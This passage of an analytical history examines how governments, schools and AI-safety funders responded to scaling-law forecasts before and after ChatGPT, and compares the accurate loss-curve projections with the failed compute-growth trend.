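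Congress had also responded to the rising cost of research. A defence law passed on 1 January 2021 ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for researchers outside the big companies. This directly addressed Brooks's 2019 complaint that most universities could no longer afford to train leading models. A task force started work in June 2021 and published its plan in January 2023, asking for $2.6 billion over six years. A pilot opened in January 2024, more than three and a half years after companies began building on GPT-3.

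People in Washington knew about the link between compute and progress. In January 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute*. It reports that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3" (AlexNet was an image-labelling network from 2012).

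CSET mainly argued that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. At that rate and at constant prices, a training run that cost $5 million in 2020, as GPT-3's did by Gwern's estimate, would have grown to cost about $1 trillion by 2025. An official who read the report would have learned that compute had driven a decade of progress and that its growth was about to slow. CSET also warned that the most influential models are not always the largest.

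### Were the chip controls a response to scaling?

On 7 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If officials did this because they expected more compute to produce more capable AI, the United States acted on the scaling projections before almost any other government.

The published reasons only partly support this. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials say that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. They cite China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and want to limit its ability to "further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for such purposes. So they believed that better chips would give China better AI, but in giving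 their reasons they do not mention language models, image generators or any trend in what larger models can do.

The technical details are more suggestive of a concern with large models. The rule covered chips that calculate very fast and can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, including Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models. Training them requires fast links because thousands of chips have to work together. But simulating a nuclear explosion on a supercomputer also requires fast links, so the threshold doesn't show which use officials had in mind.

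Some of the people involved certainly knew the argument about compute. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had both worked at CSET before joining the White House's National Security Council to work on technology policy. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, rather than staying a generation or two ahead. That policy makes more sense if extra compute keeps improving AI. It seems likely that a few officials believed the scaling projections and that this influenced the controls, but their published documents do not establish this.

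The controls also came in stages. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the government had already told Nvidia and AMD in late August to limit exports. Nvidia soon designed chips with slower links for Chinese customers, and the government did not restrict those until October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on these chips in 2024, so acting early did not keep China from competing in AI.

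The US government did not write the link between compute and capability into policy until after ChatGPT's release. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that, so the threshold would not have covered them even if the order had stayed in force.

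### Homework

In the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" among the model's possible misuses. They also found that people could barely tell its short news articles from human ones. A head teacher who read those two passages in 2020 would have had good reason to rethink homework, even without a forecast of larger models.

Very few schools or universities prepared, partly because students were not using GPT-3 in large numbers. OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021, and after that users still had to open a developer account and pay for what they generated. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had not expected AI to write school essays until 2026, so a school that relied on expert opinion would have thought it had time.

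Schools had warnings before ChatGPT. In May 2022 Mike Sharples, a professor of educational technology at Britain's Open University, published a student-style essay that GPT-3 had written, with an invented reference, and urged teachers to change how they assess students. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism-detection software, says it had been working on detecting AI writing for about two years when ChatGPT came out.

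Schools' early rules on ChatGPT show how little they had planned. Los Angeles schools blocked it on 12 December 2022 while they assessed its risks and benefits, though they could have assessed GPT-3 earlier. New York City followed in January, citing harm to learning and doubts about accuracy. Its ban covered only the schools' own devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT for homework at home. The Paris university Sciences Po forbade students to use it without disclosing that they had, and several leading Australian universities planned more exams on paper. When UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in spring 2023, fewer than 10% had any formal policy or guidance on generative AI.

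New York lifted its ban after four months. The schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the city to overlook what the technology could do for pupils and teachers. Whether schools should allow it remained unsettled, in New York and elsewhere.

More warning would have helped schools only to a limited extent. Turnitin released its detector in April 2023, and some universities soon switched it off because they did not trust it to avoid flagging honest students' work. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July because it was too inaccurate. Measures such as supervised writing and oral exams did work, but they required staff time more than early warning. Still, a school that had started preparing in 2021 could have introduced them at the beginning of a school year instead of in the middle of one.

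### Funders who expected it

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety research, had the best reason to be ready. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that by 2036 AI would be transformative, meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this estimate felt very bold at the time.

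Yet its annual reviews barely touched on language models. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky describes grants for AI policy and for making AI systems harder to fool, along with several reports on when transformative AI might arrive, including Cotra's, but he does not mention GPT-3. The priorities that Open Philanthropy set out in December 2020, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, do not mention it either. There, the organisation called which kinds of AI would matter most "an open empirical question", and it was unsure whether many policies, such as tighter regulation, would reduce the danger or increase it. It had made 17 grants that year at least partly for AI governance, up from two in 2019, but warned that such numbers vary with staff time and the opportunities it happens to find.

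A year later, Open Philanthropy was more definite about which systems mattered. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with a deadline in January 2022, offered up to $1 million per project for research that assumed advanced AI would consist of large neural networks. It asked for ways to measure "unexpected emergent capabilities", improve training from human feedback and make models truthful, and it offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. This is the clearest sign before ChatGPT of a safety funder adapting its grants to language models. But the request suggested little urgency, since it described as plausible a future in which AI would do most of the world's work "later this century".

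In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger report grants to Redwood Research, which works on making AI do what its developers intend, and to MIT for research on trends in AI and computing. They again do not discuss language models. In 2022 the organisation went further and funded "a number of projects related to understanding and aligning deep learning systems", according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

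A second large funder, the FTX Future Fund, opened and closed that year. It was financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy's assets had also lost almost half their value over the year. AI safety researchers could therefore expect less money just as public interest in their subject began to grow quickly.

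Berger (2024) writes in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the public's interest surprised Open Philanthropy but that "we weren't caught off guard by the underlying developments". Two months earlier, an Open Philanthropy newsletter had called progress in language models "surprisingly rapid". Berger helps reconcile the two statements by explaining that some colleagues had already thought such breakthroughs likely, while Berger personally came to expect more from AI because of them.

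The organisation expected the technology but lacked the staff to respond to it. Its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff making them only doubled. Cotra began making grants for technical AI safety in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and for a time she was the only person there working mainly on them. Berger concluded that the organisation had hired too slowly to take the opportunities that followed.

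The next review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), was blunter. Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and Berger calls that rate of spending "too slow" and writes that "we're now playing catchup." Senior researchers had been hard to hire, and earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Berger thinks the organisation was slow to see that better models were making such research more useful, because researchers could now test for dangers they could previously only theorise about.

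Some of this caution was reasonable in 2020. A funder whose own analyst put transformative AI at around 2050 had time to build up a field gradually, and could spend the money it saved later. That argument weakened in August 2022, when Cotra moved her estimate ten years earlier. The organisation took far longer to change its spending than its forecast.

The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and building up the field, a broader category than the $50 million covered. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. It still says staff time is the main limit on what it can do.

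## Was the slow response a mistake, given what was known?

Until GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, it was reasonable to doubt the scaling projections, and some people who relied on them had doubts too. After that, it was still reasonable to doubt that much larger models would keep improving, but this didn't excuse being unprepared for GPT-3 itself, which anyone could already read about.

### The case for doubt

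A sceptic in January 2020 could find support in the scaling laws paper itself. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their curves and expected them to break down at some point. A lower loss also did not show which abilities a model would have.

The curves also implied that large improvements would be enormously expensive. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion from similar evidence in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They reviewed 1,058 papers on tasks such as image labelling and translation, and found that progress had depended on rapidly growing amounts of computing power. They projected that cutting the error rate on ImageNet from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computation and cost around $100 billion. They also estimated that three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute.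 At that pace, better methods alone would take 15 years to reach 5%.

OpenAI and Thompson's group both extended straight lines on logarithmic axes, and both could be right because they were asking different questions. OpenAI wanted to know what the next hundredfold increase in compute would achieve, while Thompson and colleagues wanted to know how much it would cost to reach a distant target.

### A trend that failed

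Sceptics could also point to an earlier trend reported by OpenAI. In May 2018, its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. It gave reasons to expect the trend to continue: start-ups were designing chips for AI, researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once, and the largest runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars. OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman went further and told a congressional committee to expect the trend to last another five years, as Carey noted in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018).

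Doubling every 3.4 months means growing by a factor of $2^{12/3.4}$, or about 11.5, every year. CSET calculated that on the day OpenAI published GPT-3, the trend implied a model trained with 20,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out 61 months later, enough time for about 18 doublings, which multiply the compute by about 270,000. The table extends the trend from CSET's figure and compares it with Epoch AI's estimates of actual compute.

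| Model | Date | Operations on OpenAI's trend | Estimated operations | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 76 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 940 |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute actually grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2 times a year.

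People who discounted the trend were right, because nobody could have paid for it to continue. At CSET's price of about $450 per petaflop/s-day, a training run on the trend line in July 2025 would have cost $2.5 trillion. CSET calculated that the largest run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026 if the price of compute stayed the same, and only 11 months later, by May 2027, if it halved every two years.

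Carey had made much the same argument less than two months after OpenAI's post. He estimated that a company with a $20 billion research budget could keep up for about four years, and a government willing to spend 1% of US GDP on one experiment could do so for five or six. His argument did not depend on whether larger models would work better. OpenAI had written that the growth came mainly from using more chips and being willing to pay for them, so it could last only as long as there was money to fund it.

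Even Carey overestimated the growth in compute. In a 2021 post, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Alex Lyzhov found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once in the previous three years, after about ten doublings in the three years before that. His comparison may exaggerate the slowdown because it relies on OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI's figure is about 250 times Epoch AI's current estimate. But the earlier growth was real even without AlphaGo Zero, since Epoch AI's figures show compute doubling every 3.5 months between AlexNet in 2012 and Google's translation system in 2016.

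OpenAI had measured the growth in training compute correctly for its period, but that growth was unusually fast. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. It found a doubling time of 3.7 months for roughly the same years, but about six months for 2010 to 2022 as a whole and about ten months for the largest models since late 2015. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* offers a tentative explanation. Early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could grow them quickly by using more of the existing hardware. Once the experiments had caught up with that hardware, further growth required large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build.

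### Doubting too much

Moore's law, the obvious alternative for anyone who rejected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend, would have been slightly less accurate. It assumes a doubling every two years, which AI's use of compute had roughly followed before 2010. That implies about sixfold growth between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which is too low by a factor of about 270, while OpenAI's trend gives a figure for the same period that is too high by a factor of about 170.

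A broader set of models would have given a better forecast of compute growth. Epoch AI calculates that data from before GPT-3 showed compute growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest. Extended to Grok 4, those rates give an increase of between 400-fold and 20,000-fold, a wide range that includes the actual increase.

CSET correctly predicted in January 2022 that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. It also concluded that future progress would probably rely more on better algorithms and specific applications than on simply increasing compute. That conclusion was half right. Better algorithms mattered a great deal, but developers also kept increasing compute, at a slower rate that they could afford. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest training run grew about 250-fold over the next three and a half years. *The rising costs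 of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates from cloud prices that the cost of training such models grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, a $5 million run becomes a $600 million run in five years, which a large company can pay for.

### The test was cheap

Continuing the compute trend to 2025 would have cost trillions of dollars, but testing whether the loss curve held for another factor of 100 took only one training run. Sevilla and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for GPT-3, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*), and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. Carey thought the final AlphaGo Zero run had cost only about $3 million, because Google pays far less for its own chips than it charges customers. So at least one large laboratory was already spending similar amounts on game-playing programs.

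A laboratory could justify a $5 million test without believing the projection. If it gave the curve a 10% chance of holding, the test was worth running as long as success would be worth more than $50 million. For a company with Google's revenue, a better language model could easily be worth that.

Few proposals for a $5 million experiment with a small chance of a huge payoff came with a curve that had already held over seven orders of magnitude. This argument therefore wouldn't justify every such experiment that researchers at a large laboratory can think of. The risk was also smaller than it looked, because if the curve had flattened gradually on the way to GPT-3, OpenAI would still have had the best language model in the world, though a weaker one than it had hoped for.

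OpenAI ran the test, and the loss was within about 3% of the projection. It was still unclear whether the next hundredfold increase would work, or what a model of that size could do, but the result was enough for anyone whose plans depended only on what GPT-3 could already do. Even a ministry or university that believed progress would stop in June 2020 had good reason to think about how GPT-3 could affect essays, propaganda and customer service.

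Modest preparations that proved unnecessary would also have done less harm than being unprepared. If a school had redesigned its assessments in 2021 and language models had then stalled, it would have wasted some staff time but might have ended up with better exams. Expensive or irreversible steps, such as a strict law, needed stronger evidence.

### What counts as ignoring a forecast?

Hindsight can easily make us unfair to people who did not act. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. Those who were told how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In another study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people tended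 to remember giving higher odds to the events that happened than they had actually given.

By 2022, Gwern was complaining that researchers who had scoffed at the GPT-3 paper now treated its results as too obvious to be interesting. The best protection against this kind of hindsight is to look at what people wrote or staked beforehand. Even Tom Brown, who could see OpenAI's internal results, recalled giving GPT-3 only about a 60% chance of staying on the scaling curve, so an outsider's estimate of 30% would not have been foolish.

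Organisations also struggle to tell in advance which signs matter, as Roberta Wohlstetter described in her 1962 history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American officials had plenty of signs that an attack was coming, but they also had many that pointed elsewhere, and they could tell which ones mattered only once the attack had happened. A government adviser following AI in 2020 had the scaling laws to consider, but also OpenAI's failing compute trend, Thompson and colleagues' warning about costs, and several years of broken promises about self-driving cars.

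An organisation can fairly be said to have ignored a correct forecast only if the forecast reached someone there who could understand it. There must also have been a step worth taking even if the forecast had only a modest chance of being right, and the organisation must have had no considered reason for not taking it.

Hardly anyone outside the laboratories had heard of the January 2020 paper, so by this standard they did not ignore it. Google's executives did not ignore Noam Shazeer's case for chatbots either. They considered it and refused a release, which may have been a bad decision. The same is true of the EU negotiators who discussed general-purpose AI in 2021 and then exempted it.

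Schools are harder to judge. Few teachers read machine-learning papers, so the GPT-3 paper's warning about essay fraud did not reach them. Mike Sharples wrote an article for educators in May 2022, but that was only six months before ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy's slow response comes closest to being a mistake. It had its own forecast, the money to act on it and staff who took it seriously, and it has since said that it moved too slowly.

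### Why did so few act?

The slow response has at least seven plausible explanations. One way to test each is to look for an organisation that acted despite facing the proposed obstacle.

| Obstacle | Who faced it and acted |
|---|---|
| The projection was in nats per token, a unit few people use | Microsoft, which invested after seeing what a larger model did for Google Search |
| OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 | Naver and AI21 Labs, which trained their own models, and Turnitin, which started work on detecting AI writing |
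| Training was expensive | BigScience's volunteers and Tsinghua University |
| Researchers get more credit for new methods than for larger models | DeepMind, which trained Gopher and Chinchilla |
| A chatbot might embarrass its maker | Meta, which opened BlenderBot 3 and Galactica to the public |
| The pandemic took up everyone's attention | DeepMind, which trained Gopher in late 2020 |
| Responding was nobody's job | None |

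An exception shows that an obstacle could be overcome, but the obstacle may still have made a difference. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some people smoke for 60 years and never get it. Different obstacles also affected different organisations, so a single obstacle is unlikely to explain the whole delay.

The strange unit would have put off most readers of the January 2020 paper, but this mattered for only four months, until the GPT-3 paper reported results on sums, translations and news articles, which anyone can understand.

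Cost is a poor explanation for the large companies' slow response. AI21 Labs, Inspur, BigScience and Tsinghua all had far less money than Google, yet Epoch AI estimates that each trained a model with slightly more compute than GPT-3. Cost did stop most university groups, and BigScience could train its model only because it had access to a public supercomputer. But schools and governments did not need to train a model in order to prepare.

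Restricted access probably did more harm, because it affected what people thought AI could do. Gwern argued in 2022 that the gap between the best AI and the AI most people used was the widest it had been in a long time. People judged the field by free translations, automatic captions and Amazon's Alexa, and couldn't have guessed from those what PaLM could do. A demonstration anyone could try would have corrected that impression, as ChatGPT eventually did.

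Researchers' incentives may explain why so many academics looked down on scaling, which Gwern describes them dismissing as "just 'engineering'". But a company can assign people to a project even if it would win them little credit at conferences. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher even though it hired from the same universities and published at the same conferences as other labs.

Fear of embarrassment explains why companies kept their models private, but not why they were slow to train them. The fear was reasonable, as Meta found with Galactica. Still, Microsoft backed OpenAI after an even more famous embarrassment with its chatbot Tay.

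Gwern partly blames the pandemic for the slow response. Early in 2020, Gwern decided to stop researching Covid-19 and concentrate on deep learning, and thinks most people did the opposite. The pandemic also contributed to a chip shortage. Sevilla and colleagues report that graphics processors sold for up to three times the recommended price in Germany and Austria in 2021, and suggest the shortage may have slowed the growth of the largest models. Yet governments still worked on AI policy during the pandemic. The European Commission drafted its AI Act, and the US Congress ordered a study of shared computing for researchers. The pandemic is a better excuse for schools, which spent much of those two years closing, reopening and teaching online.

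The best remaining explanation for the slow response of governments and schools is that nobody there had the job of responding. Turnitin acted early because detecting copied work is its business. In Washington, where AI policy was mostly about defence and China, nobody was assigned to ask what a fluent text generator would do to homework or public services. No organisation responded early without someone responsible for doing so, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because organisations that decide to act usually start by giving someone the job. Open Philanthropy's record also shows that having people responsible for a problem does not guarantee a quick response.

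### The forecasts people forget

The people who believed in scaling are well known partly because they were right. Suppose 1,000 people each make a bold prediction that has a 5% chance of coming true. About 50 of them will be right, and those are the ones whose essays people still read years later. To judge whether the believers had real insight, we also need to know how many equally confident people used similar reasoning and were wrong.

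Some of the same people made both accurate and inaccurate forecasts. Dario Amodei co-wrote both "AI and Compute" and the scaling laws paper, each of which fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to several orders of magnitude of data. The compute trend was off by a factor of more than 900 after seven years, while the loss curve was nearly exact at its first big test. Only the loss curve became part of Amodei's reputation for foresight. Ilya Sutskever correctly predicted in 2017 that OpenAI would need far more hardware, but he also expected robotics to be solved within three years, which it wasn't.

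Gwern's 2022 forecasts were also mixed. Gwern suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, which was a very good guess, but wrongly expected the largest companies to keep their best models from the public. Gwern also predicted that the largest image models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered pictures, and later noted that this was still unproven.

Selective memory also distorts the doubters' reputation. People quote nostalgebraist's "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" because the title looks wrong in hindsight, although nostalgebraist accepted that the loss would keep falling. Hardly anyone remembers Carey or Lyzhov, who correctly doubted a different projection.

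A fair sample would consist of projections rather than people. It could include every paper from 2015 to 2020 that fitted a technological trend and extended it at least tenfold beyond its data, with all of them scored on the same date. The sample would include companies' missed promises of self-driving taxis by about 2020 and official agencies' forecasts of solar power, which were repeatedly too low. It is not clear that anyone has assembled such a sample. The closest substitutes are the 2016 survey of researchers and the Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Both fixed their questions before anyone knew the answers, but they recorded opinions rather than testing published curves.

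The projections in this history are a small and biased sample because they were chosen for their importance to the story. OpenAI's loss curve was accurate, and Baidu's 2019 projection was at least roughly right. OpenAI's advice on dividing compute between model size and text was wrong, as were its compute trend and the 2021 extrapolation of scores on the MATH test. The successful projections described how a network's error responds to things an experimenter can control. Two of the three failures depended on what people would do. One assumed they would keep raising their spending at the same rate, and the other assumed they would keep using the same methods. A careful reader in 2020 could have used that difference to trust the loss curve more than the compute trend.
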